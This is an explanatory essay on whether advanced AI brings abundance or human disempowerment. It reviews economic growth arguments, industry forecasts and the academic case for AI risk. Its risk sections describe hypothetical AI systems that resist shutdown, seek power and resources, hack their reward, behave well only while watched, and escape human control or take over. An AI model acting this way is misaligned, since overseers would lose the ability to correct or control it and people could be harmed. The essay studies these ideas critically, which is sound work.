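# Will advanced AI bring an age of plenty, or machines that have no use for people?

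## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that would otherwise require human thought, such as translating a contract, reading an X-ray or writing a program. Robotics uses such software to control physical machines. Both fields have advanced quickly in the 2020s. Some people who follow them expect machines to make food, medicine and free time plentiful for everyone. Others expect people to lose control to systems far more capable than themselves, and in the worst version of this outcome, those systems come to treat humans as unnecessary.

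Both expectations are older than advanced AI. The British statistician I. J. Good described them in a lecture at IBM in December 1958. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people would one day build a machine able to design a better machine. Machines would then take over "all the problems of science and technology", and nobody would need to work. He thought that whether this led "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem.

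### Plenty, shares and control

The dispute combines three largely separate questions: whether machines will make goods plentiful, whether people will share in those goods, and whether people will still decide what happens.

A professor of statistics writing in Mint, an Indian business newspaper, usefully separates the question of plenty from the questions of who owns the machines and who makes the decisions. He points out that robots may make goods plentiful without making land plentiful, and that computing power, energy and data can stay scarce too. Somebody will also own the machines. Suppose AI lets 100 employees do what once took 110. Ten jobs go, although no machine has replaced any worker outright. If thousands of companies do the same, it is no longer obvious who will have the income to enjoy the cheap goods. He also takes up the historian Yuval Noah Harari's worry that a machine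 with information about what frightens and delights a person may influence that person's decisions so effectively that it becomes hard to tell who made them.

A full yes to the question about goods would mean *post-scarcity*, a condition in which machines supply basic goods and services so cheaply that nobody needs to work to have them. Tap water in a rich city comes close. A café will give a stranger a glass for free because one more glass costs it almost nothing. Under post-scarcity, food, heating and medical care would be almost free too. Some things, such as houses by the sea, would still be scarce, and people would still compete for them.

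### The machines

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as people. For example, an office worker might do the accounts on Monday, draft a lease on Tuesday and learn an unfamiliar stock system by Friday. An AGI could do the same job without anyone building a new program for each task.

Researchers disagree on how to test for artificial general intelligence (AGI). *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and proposes measuring it with the tests psychologists use on people. By that standard, the systems of 2025 had a narrower range of abilities than educated people but were far better at some tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) calls this profile "jagged" and names long-term memory as one of the gaps. *AI Must Embrace Specialization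 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects human ability as the standard, arguing that human thinking is not general either. It also criticizes a definition by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for covering only cognitive tasks and leaving out physical ones such as walking. Two people who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore agree on all the facts about the machines.

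*Superintelligence* is AI that far outperforms the best humans in almost every field. In chess, a program on an ordinary phone can beat the world champion, and nobody expects the champion to catch up. A superintelligence would also have a similar lead in law, medicine, engineering and persuasion.

By that definition, a superintelligence doesn't need a body, so the phrase "superintelligent robots" combines two things that can exist separately. A robot vacuum cleaner has a body and hardly any intelligence. A superintelligence might have no body and still get a great deal done in the physical world. It could work through software that runs a bank or a power grid, pay people over the internet to do errands, perhaps without their knowing who hired them, or send orders remotely to factory machines and drones. A metal killer like the one in *The Terminator* is only one form the danger could take,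 and not an especially likely one.

The danger an AI poses to people depends less on whether it has a body than on which tools it can use, with what permissions and under whose supervision. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system may excel at mathematics or programming and still have little influence outside the setting in which people use it. An age of plenty, however, does require machines with bodies, since someone or something has to harvest the wheat and lay the pipes.

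Many of the worries concern *AI agents*, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by acting through tools. A chatbot asked for the cheapest flight to Lisbon only replies, while an agent compares the fares, books a seat, pays for it and rebooks if the airline cancels. The agent chooses the intermediate steps, checks the results and continues without a person's approval at each stage. Sienicki and Sienicki treat this autonomy as a matter of engineering and of what the operator permits, and it implies nothing about whether the agent is conscious.

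### Losing control

*Alignment* is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend, and misalignment is the lack of it. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they close, some will hang up on difficult customers to earn more, which is not what the manager wanted. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding high scores, so a system can, without any malice, learn to pursue a high score rather than what the developers intended.

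*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, redirect or shut down important AI systems. Suppose a shop hands its ordering, pricing and payroll to one piece of software and lets go the staff who did that work. After a few years, the owner may be unable to switch the software off without closing the shop. The owner would be equally stuck if the software had instead changed the passwords. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. An *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize power, is a case of the second.

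According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI systems would need three things for any of this to happen: the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability harmfully, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Much of the disagreement is about the tendency, because ability is comparatively easy to test and the people who deploy a system largely control the opportunity.

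*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. Permanence is the hardest part of this definition to meet, and Sienicki and Sienicki apply it strictly. A catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if some people survived, and societies might still rebuild after a collapse that lasted centuries. They therefore want separate evidence that a first failure would happen, that it would spread, and that humanity could not recover, because evidence that AI can cause serious harm does not show that it can end humanity.

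### Four outcomes and four positions

Crossing the question about goods with the question about who decides gives four outcomes.

| | People still decide what happens | People no longer decide |
|---|---|---|
| Goods become plentiful | Plenty under human control: machines do most of the work, and people can still change the rules or switch the machines off | Plenty without human control: people live in comfort and have no say |
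| Goods stay scarce | Something like the present: AI is a useful tool, and most people work for a living | Neither plenty nor control: people lose their say and get nothing for it, with extinction as the extreme case |

The top right cell is an outcome that a choice between plenty and doom leaves out. Sienicki and Sienicki write that humans might remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any meaningful influence over where civilization goes. Elon Musk's forecast seems to belong in that cell too, since, as Mint reports it, money might scarcely matter by 2036 and humans might no longer be in control within a decade. A society that hands decisions to machines but can take them back is still in the left-hand column.

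One limitation of the table is that it doesn't show how widely wealth and power are shared. "People still decide" could describe a democracy or rule by a dozen owners of robot factories.

There are four positions in the debate. Optimists think AI and robots will make most goods so cheap that everyone can live well without having to work. Those who fear a takeover think superintelligent machines, pursuing aims nobody meant to give them, could push people aside and would have no reason to keep them. Others fear gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence as AI replaces them in work, government and culture, without any machine seizing power. Sceptics think neither plenty nor catastrophe is coming, at least on anything like the scale or timetable the other camps expect.

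### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Why would anyone expect machines to go from roughly human ability to something far beyond it? The classic reason comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. (The usual word is now superintelligent.)
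2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and so on. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

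In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers restates the core idea as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

The first three steps are hard to dispute because they follow almost directly from the definition. The conclusion depends mainly on step 4. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small and the next round may take a long time. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress may level off. New machines may also need chips, electricity and slow experiments, which greater intelligence can speed up only so far. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his steps don't justify that certainty.

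The argument also starts with a machine already far more capable than people, so it needs to explain how machines would get from ordinary ability to that point. Good offered an explanation, but called it only "fairly probable". B. V. Bowden had argued on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine only as clever as a person, since having children is an easier way to produce a human brain. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost.

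An article in Gizmodo quotes the passage but stops just before the proviso about control. Good was enthusiastic about the machine but saw the danger. His paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. He took an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and suggested valuing the machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes". He then conceded that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might "become redundant". His remedy, in the 1959 text, was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", an idea that became known as alignment decades later.

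Good's forecasts have held up less well than his argument. In the lecture he guessed that if a really useful artificial brain came within a century, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant arriving between about 1972 and 1989. He also thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to the critical size, which would leave people little time to adapt. AI systems have been useful for years without setting off the explosion he described, though the machines of 2026 could turn out to be near the critical size.

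### AI systems in late November 2026

By late November 2026 AI systems could do some intellectual work that very few people can do, but they still failed at a good deal of routine work. OpenAI had begun to roll out GPT-6 to all ChatGPT users on 7 October, and its rival Anthropic released a stronger Claude model, Fable 5.2, on 9 November. According to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the mathematician Levent Alpöge used a research version of Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and the communities behind the proof-checking tools Lean and Mathlib said that they had verified the proof. If that account holds up, it is a major result, in a field where a computer can check every line. Results in other kinds of work were more mixed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists the vendors' own claimed scores,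 not independent test results. By those scores, Fable 5.2 reached 89.3% on OSWorld 2.1, a test of operating a computer, but only 51.4% on AutomationBench, where Google's Gemini 4 Carbon got 53.9%. In robotics, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, but it was still far from able to do any job in the factory. It was less clear how well people could control AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* had found in February that AI systems showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, though not at levels that would enable it, but newer models have since overtaken the ones it assessed. In November Exame, relaying interviews by the news site Axios, wrote that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic found some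 unreleased models both more capable and harder to control in internal tests. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November that it keeps models in sealed-off test environments during research and monitors them closely when its own staff use them for work.

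## The case that plenty will follow

The best-known forecast of plenty comes from Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. In July 2026 he told The Economist that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in roughly five years, and that the most likely result was "an age of amazing abundance where anyone can have anything they can think of". He thought a global nuclear war could still prevent it, and he invited people to check the forecast in 2036. In the transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), the editor who interviewed him, Zanny Minton Beddoes, asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. He replied, "I think it is unlikely". He evidently meant that human control was unlikely, since he went on to say that it was hard to imagine chimpanzees being in charge of people.

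Musk doesn't treat this as a reason to stop. He said he couldn't halt the progress of AI and robots even if he wanted to, and that people probably shouldn't press a stop button if one existed. When Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, he said the risk was "not zero" and that he had decided to look on the bright side, without repeating or withdrawing the figure.

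He argues that people want money to buy goods and services, so they would have no reason to want it if machines supplied more of both than anyone could consume. Fortune (2026) reported that in June he had predicted AI and robots would "run out of things to do for humans". Minton Beddoes asked how people who had lost their jobs would live in the meantime. According to NDTV Profit, he answered that the Treasury should send people cheques, and when she said this would cause inflation, he predicted deflation instead.

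Musk reasons that prices depend on the ratio of money to goods. If output doubles while the amount of money grows by half, prices fall by about a quarter, provided that people spend at the same pace as before. This is ordinary economics, but it shows only that goods would get cheaper. People would still need money to buy them, and more of it for things like houses by the sea. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* points out a related oddity in Musk's position, which is that he says he is fine with paying "trillions in tax" yet expects money to be irrelevant within a decade.

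In late 2025, Elon Musk predicted that work would be optional in 10 to 20 years (Rogelberg, 2025), and he has since settled on the early end of that range.

### What the heads of the AI companies expect

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, describes a smoother path. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that the process had so far been much less weird than it seemed it should be. He expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear (quoted in TechRadar, *We are past the event horizon*) but thinks people will get better things just as quickly. By the early 2030s, he expects abundant intelligence to supply ideas and abundant energy to carry them out (summarized in Faster, Please!, *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*).

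Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held a version of this view since he co-founded the company, whose early aim was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". In August 2025 he told the Guardian that the change could be ten times as big as the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times as fast. He calls the good outcome "radical abundance". For the scientific half of the claim, he can already point to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

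Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, makes the fullest case for plenty in *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024). He had been wary of making it, partly because a company that talks up the benefits of its own product can sound like a propagandist. The essay starts from what he calls powerful AI, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can do anything a person can do with a computer and an internet connection, and works on a task by itself for days or weeks. This AI has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Its owners can run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what it could do in its first 5 to 10 years if everything went right.

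Amodei thinks medicine could make 50 to 100 years of progress in that time, enough to cure or prevent most physical and mental illness. He thinks economic growth of 10 to 20% a year may also be possible. He is less confident about growth and inequality than about invention, because corruption, weak institutions and distrust of new treatments can slow an economy.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, or between 2031 and 2036. The fast timetable in the 2024 essay, 7 to 12 years, gave the same dates. But he now wants companies to slow down along the way, and in June he warned in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the economy could get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality".

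All four men stand to gain if investors believe them. Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) reports a kinder explanation for forecasts of explosive growth, from the economist Benjamin Moll. He thinks AI insiders see what is happening in their own part of the technology industry and assume the whole economy will follow. He compares them to the German industrialists who warned in 2022 that losing Russian gas would wreck the economy. Still, a forecast can be right even if the person making it is self-interested or has a narrow view, and the economic argument behind these forecasts can be checked separately.

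### Growth when machines replace workers

Part of the argument needs no inventions beyond machines that can do everything workers do. We can see why such machines would matter by starting with an economy in which machines still need people.

Suppose an economy's machines and buildings (its *capital*) are worth 300, and it produces goods worth 100 a year. People save a quarter of this and spend the 25 on new machines. Over the same year, 5% of the old capital, worth 15, wears out, so the capital grows by 10, or 3.3%.

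If the capital then doubles to 600 while the number of workers stays the same, output won't double, because a farm with one driver gets little out of a second tractor. On the common textbook assumption that output rises with the cube root of capital, it rises only to 126. A quarter of that is 31.5, and wear now takes 30, so the capital hardly grows. Further growth has to come from better technology or more workers.

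If machines do all the work, the second tractor brings its own driver. Capital of 600 produces 200, people invest 50, wear takes 30, and the capital again grows by 3.3%. It can go on doing so for as long as there is room and raw material for more machines. The general rule is:

growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Depreciation is the share of capital that wears out each year. With the numbers above, the rule gives

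25% × 1/3 − 5% = 3.3% a year.

If each unit of capital produced twice as much, it would give

25% × 2/3 − 5% = 11.7% a year.

Doubling the productivity of machines more than triples growth, from 3.3% to 11.7% a year, because the machines wear out no faster than before. The economy then doubles in a little over six years instead of about 21.

The first result, 3.3% growth, is rather modest, since many countries have grown that fast with human workers. Replacing the workers keeps growth from running down, but on these numbers it doesn't make growth explosive. To reach Amodei's 10 to 20% with the same saving and wear, each unit of capital would have to produce 0.6 to 1.0 units of output a year, roughly two to three times the figure in the example. People could also save more, but to reach 20% by saving alone they would have to invest three quarters of everything they produced, which would leave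 little to consume until later.

Machines that work through the night would help make capital this much more productive, and so would cheaper machines. Altman imagines that people build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and that those robots then run the whole supply chain, from digging up minerals to driving the trucks and staffing the factories that make more robots. If a robot's price is mostly the cost of labour along that chain, the price should fall a long way once robots do the labour, and the same spending would then buy many more of them.

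The rule depends on machines replacing people completely, which past machines never did. Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that when machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, so their work becomes more valuable. Even when machines took over nearly all the work on farms, where 90% of Americans once lived, people moved to factories and later to offices. He thinks this probably won't happen again, because an AI that matches the general range of human thinking would also be good at the new jobs people might otherwise move into, making it a substitute for labour in general.

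Vinod Khosla, a Silicon Valley investor, draws the same contrast. He thinks AI replaces human brainpower, whereas the microprocessor and the internet amplified it. *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Khosla accepted Musk's date for the end of money "only if the politics permits". The growth rule doesn't address the politics either, because it describes how much machines produce but not who owns them. The rule is also fragile, because some of the diminishing returns would come back if even a few essential tasks still needed people, or if land or copper ran short.

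Even at the top of Amodei's range, plenty would take a while to reach everyone. He gives yearly output per person as about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. If output per person grew 20% a year, sub-Saharan Africa would take about 20 years to reach today's US level. At 10%, it would take 38. Either would be astonishing by historical standards, but both would miss Musk's date, which is ten years away.

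### Faster science

The second part of the argument is that AI speeds up research. Research can make capital more productive. For example, a better battery lets the same robot work a longer shift. Research can also create things that no quantity of today's machines could supply, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

Amodei makes the case for biology, a field in which he used to work. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, accounts for more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold, and he has three reasons:

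- The same few people tend to make these discoveries again and again, so skill probably matters more than luck.
- Many discoveries could have come sooner. Biologists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes.
- Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many at once.

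I think many biologists would say the second reason is weaker than it looks, because an idea that seems obvious afterwards may still have needed other tools and knowledge first.

Experiments take time however clever the experimenter is. Cells need days to grow, and trials on people can take years. This is why Amodei doubts that anyone could get 100 years of progress in a single year. But a delay on each project doesn't limit how many projects can run at once. Suppose a drug takes two years to design and eight to test. An AI that designs it instantly saves only two of the ten years. If it instantly designs a hundred drugs, though, all of them can be tested at the same time, and patients get a hundred drugs after eight years.

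Amodei also expects testing to get faster. Much of it is slow because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge trials to detect any benefit. The first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 worked very well, and regulators approved them in nine months. But a typical drug still spends seven to eight years in the American or European approval process. In June 2026 he wrote that without reform, AI would jam the system. His timetable for medicine therefore depends on new drugs having much larger effects than today's and on regulators changing their rules in time.

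### How much research AI already does

AI research is a special case because it can produce AI that is better at research. This is the loop Good described, and Amodei believes it has begun. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its next generation.

Anthropic published a measure of this the same month, by which Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work. Even if Claude did its share instantly, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast if the other 74% took as long as before.

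OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose what to study. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed human intervention. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, also from September, the writer Ramez Naam interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, AI may be helping to improve AI without the pace of improvement yet increasing.

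Mathematics provides cleaner evidence, because a computer can check a proof and researchers don't have to wait for lab work. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Exame reported holds up, it shows that AI can contribute to work at the very top of a field. It is weaker evidence about fields where researchers have to study living cells to find the answer. AlphaFold solved an important problem in biology after decades of human effort, but Amodei himself calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain. His forecast requires an AI that can do a biologist's whole job, including deciding which experiment to run next.

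The effect is smaller still in ordinary offices. Ramp, which tracks what businesses spend on AI tools, found that 56.1% of them were paying for some in August 2026, only 0.4 percentage points more than in July. Its economist, Ara Kharazian, told Fortune he didn't believe AI companies had yet built a product, apart from coding agents, that meaningfully raised productivity for most white-collar workers. Amodei replies to this kind of evidence that slow adoption only delays the change. He expects new firms to help or replace old ones that are slow to use AI.

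### What AI work costs

Cheap goods need cheap machine labour, and optimists can point to a steep fall in the price of AI. AI companies charge by the *token*, a piece of text somewhat shorter than a word. According to Stanford University's AI Index Report for 2025, the price of a million tokens from a model about as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell from $20 in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Altman expects that once machines build the data centres too, intelligence will cost little more than the electricity it runs on. He put the electricity used by an average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, a dollar would buy enough for about 29,000 queries.

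Customers, however, want finished jobs, and the price of a finished job is harder to determine. An agent fixing a fault in a program may use tokens to read dozens of files and to try and test several repairs. If the price per token drops to a tenth and the agent uses thirty times as many, the job costs three times as much. The customer may still gain, if no earlier system could do the job at any price. A person may also have to be paid to check the result. The falling token price is good evidence that a fixed level of ability gets cheaper quickly, but much weaker evidence that the most capable systems will do a day's work for next to nothing.

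### Robots

For physical goods, the forecasts depend on robots. Musk expects humanoid robots to outnumber people eventually, Fortune reported, and Tesla is manufacturing its own. Robots don't need to look human to be useful, but a human shape would let them use the stairs, tools and kitchens that people have already built.

So far humanoid robots have done best at repetitive jobs in places that don't change much. In 2025 the American company Figure reported that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina. Homes are harder because no two are alike. When another company, 1X, began taking orders that October for a $20,000 household robot, it planned for human operators to guide the machine remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

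Reliability is a large part of the difficulty. The 96% success rate that Google DeepMind's software achieved at Mercedes-Benz may be good enough for sorting parts. But if cooking dinner takes 20 steps, a robot that gets each one right 96% of the time and can't correct its mistakes will produce dinner on only 44% of evenings.

There are also very few of these robots. The research firm Omdia estimated that manufacturers shipped about 13,000 humanoids in 2025. If shipments doubled every year and no robots wore out, the total would pass Altman's first million in 2031. By 2036, the year Musk expects money to stop mattering, there would be about 53 million, or about one for every 160 people. Doubling every year is only a guess, and growth from such a small base could be faster for a time. Altman argues that the pace would change once robots could build robots, but on this schedule they would have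 just five years to do it before Musk's deadline.

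## The case that superintelligent machines would find humans unnecessary

Every AI system in 2026 depends on people who run power stations, drive trucks and replace broken chips. Robots that build robots would bring prices down. But if machines take over all of that work, as the optimists' growth rule requires, they can also keep running without people. Pessimists ask why machines far more capable than humans would then continue to accommodate them.

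*The Basic AI Drives*, by the computer scientist Omohundro (2008), supplied the core of the argument. The philosopher Bostrom named its two main claims in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and brought them to a wide readership with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) split the argument into six premises to estimate its probability. The bleakest version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to a critical review, Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine*, they think any lab or nation that built a superintelligence would doom everyone. They don't object to superhuman minds forever, though, and in a footnote they look forward to minds from Earth one day filling the stars "with fun and wonder".

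Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. People build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Intelligence doesn't give a system good goals, and its developers may fail to give it the ones they intended.
3. Whatever its goal, a system can usually get further by staying switched on, gathering resources and preventing interference.
4. In time such systems run their own power stations, factories and repairs, and no longer need people.
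5. People are still in the way, because they might interfere or because they use land and energy that the systems could use. So the systems get rid of them.

The fifth step needs a motive that the fourth doesn't supply. Most homeowners have no use for the swallows under the roof but leave them there. They remove the nest when it blocks a gutter or when they want to build an extension.

### Intelligence and goals

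Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. On that definition, a superb planner might have no goal except to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay, and making it more intelligent would only make it better at counting them.

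In a more practical example from Carlsmith, engineers program a system to lose at chess. Greater intelligence makes it better at losing, but it won't discover that it ought to be winning, even after it learns what people mean by "ought".

Bostrom argues that a very intelligent system might not work out what is right and then do it, though some people expect it to. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, a system might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever it takes to understand them. Carlsmith allows that intelligent agents might end up with similar aims for other reasons, such as the benefits of cooperation. But he thinks it unwise to depend on this when one side is much stronger, and he sees the history of atrocities by intelligent humans as a reason for concern.

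The thesis is easy to overstate. It concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not which are likely. AI companies train their systems to be useful to people, and a machine that cared only about counting grains of sand would not be useful. The argument therefore requires a separate reason to expect training to go wrong.

Carlsmith's reason, as in the call-centre example, is that developers select for what they can measure and don't directly control what the system ends up pursuing. Omohundro (2009) shows in *AGI-08 Talk* how hard it can be to spot the difference between the two. He imagines a chess robot with a register that counts its wins. If its goal is to maximize the number in the register, it can raise the number directly and never play. But during training, when the register and the wins go up together, an outside observer couldn't tell this goal from the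 goal of winning.

More worrying, a system might behave well only while people are checking. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists among its preconditions that some systems will know whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but calls it a fairly specific behaviour. The system would have to care about what happens after its release, gain enough from being out in the world, and fool testers who are looking for this deception.

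### Why so many goals call for the same means

Omohundro's chess robot also illustrates the third step. He said in the talk that it would "basically behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". Suppose the robot really has the goal of playing good chess, and rates each action by how much good chess will follow. If its owner switches it off, no chess follows, so it rates any action that prevents this higher than allowing it, although nobody programmed it to protect itself. If the owner tries to make it play checkers as well, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to prevent that too. More computing power means better moves, so it has a reason to get more, and nothing in its goal counts against taking it from somebody else.

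In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro put the part of his argument about switching off into a single sentence. He reported that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends, but that audience members at some of his lectures had stood up red in the face and screamed at him.

Bostrom uses the term *instrumental convergence* for the general claim that some means are useful for such a wide range of goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes Omohundro's word "drives" because it suggests an urge, and nobody would say that people have a drive to file a tax return, even though most have good reason to file one.

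Both men allow for exceptions. Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so engineers may be able to prevent them. Bostrom's reasoning about survival applies to goals about the future. A robot whose only goal is to finish its current game has no reason to avoid being switched off afterwards. Software that can copy itself also needn't protect any particular machine, as long as some copy with the same goal keeps running.

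### A theorem about keeping options open

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this reasoning into mathematical form. A much simplified example is a robot that has to choose between two doors. The left one leads to a switch that turns the robot off for good. The right one leads to a kitchen and a garden, and the robot can settle in either. It earns points for every minute in the state where it ends up and always makes the choice that earns the most in the long run.

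Let the three end states (off, kitchen and garden) be worth 5, 1 and 0 points in some order. In two of the six possible orders, being off is worth 5 points, so the robot does best to turn left. In the other four, it does best to turn right. If the right door led to nine rooms instead of two, turning left would be best in only a tenth of the orders. Staying on is usually better because it leaves several outcomes open, and one of them usually has the highest score. This is true even though the robot places no value on survival itself.

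Turner and colleagues define power in the same spirit, as how well an agent can do from a given position on average, over many possible goals. If the points for each end state are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2. An agent that can pick the better of two can expect 2/3. With *n* to choose from, it can expect

*n* / (*n* + 1),

which is 9/10 for nine rooms. So having more options means having more power, and an agent seeks power when it moves to a position with more of it.

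The theorem also covers much more complicated worlds, including ones with chance events. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, walking into a ghost leads only to a "game over" screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other outcomes possible. Staying alive is therefore best under most ways of scoring the game, even though most of those ways are very different from the game's real scoring.

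But the theorem describes agents that always make the best possible choice, in worlds with a finite number of states that they can fully observe. Trained AI systems rarely meet these conditions. An agent that cares only about its next step may have no preference for the door with more behind it. "Most" also counts every shuffle of the points equally, whereas developers choose the points deliberately. They could try to make being off score highest whenever the owner wants the system off, though Turner and colleagues warn that rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking may be hard to find.

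The largest gap in the argument is that an agent can keep its options open without taking options from people. The robot in the example hurts nobody by turning right. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but they write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking takes power away from other agents. Their result makes it harder to dismiss resistance to shutdown as a projection of human feelings onto machines, but only experiments on real systems can settle how they behave.

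### Doing without people

A system with reasons to gather power still can't dispense with people while it relies on their work. Carlsmith discusses what it would need, including computing power, money, factories and weapons, and concludes that getting from seeking power to holding it is "non-trivial". A chip factory costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. A system that outperforms the best individual worker may still be less capable than the best organizations, especially if they have well-behaved AI helping them.

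At first, a misaligned system would depend on the people it had reason to remove. Carlsmith thinks it might keep behaving well long after its release, because openly seeking power would risk detection and correction. Good behaviour in those years would be weak evidence of how it would act later.

In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the biophysicist Stock describes a doomsday scenario, although he doesn't believe in such scenarios himself. Over a hundred years, people hand their vehicles, shops, factories and homes to AI and train robots to do everything that humans now do, until they can no longer manage without the machines. Then one day the AI turns itself off, and the whole world goes dark.

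Even this might not kill everyone, since people live in many different places and circumstances, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out. Villages that grow their own food might survive a worldwide blackout. A machine that meant to kill everyone would have to spend resources searching for survivors, so it would need a strong reason to do so.

Carlsmith describes how a system could have reason to harm people without hating them. If they threaten its plans or compete with it for resources, harming them may help it. The threat of interference, which is roughly Skynet's motive in the *Terminator* films, is greatest while people can still switch the system off, but that is also when an attack is most likely to fail. Once the system is strong enough to win easily, people pose less of a threat. They might still build a second superintelligence with other goals, but the system could prevent that by controlling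 the chip factories, without killing anyone.

Kornetzke (2026) argues in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence* that even a superintelligence that came to see people as a threat could negotiate, deter them, isolate itself or make itself indispensable, and that it might have options nobody has thought of. He complains that pessimists imagine the machine inventing whatever it needs to win a war but nothing that would make the war pointless. This is a fair objection to the conclusion that the machine would wipe people out. It is less reassuring about control, since a system that has made itself impossible to switch off has ended human control, whether or not it harms anybody.

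### Whether people would stay useful

A superintelligence would have reason to keep people for their work only until robots could do it. Stock remarks that people already build data centres, make chips and mine rare earths for AI, and he asks why any superintelligence would get rid of such willing servants, who are "pretty cheap too". But in his own scenario, robots learn to do all human work. After that, a superintelligence might still have reason to keep a few people as insurance against an unforeseen crisis.

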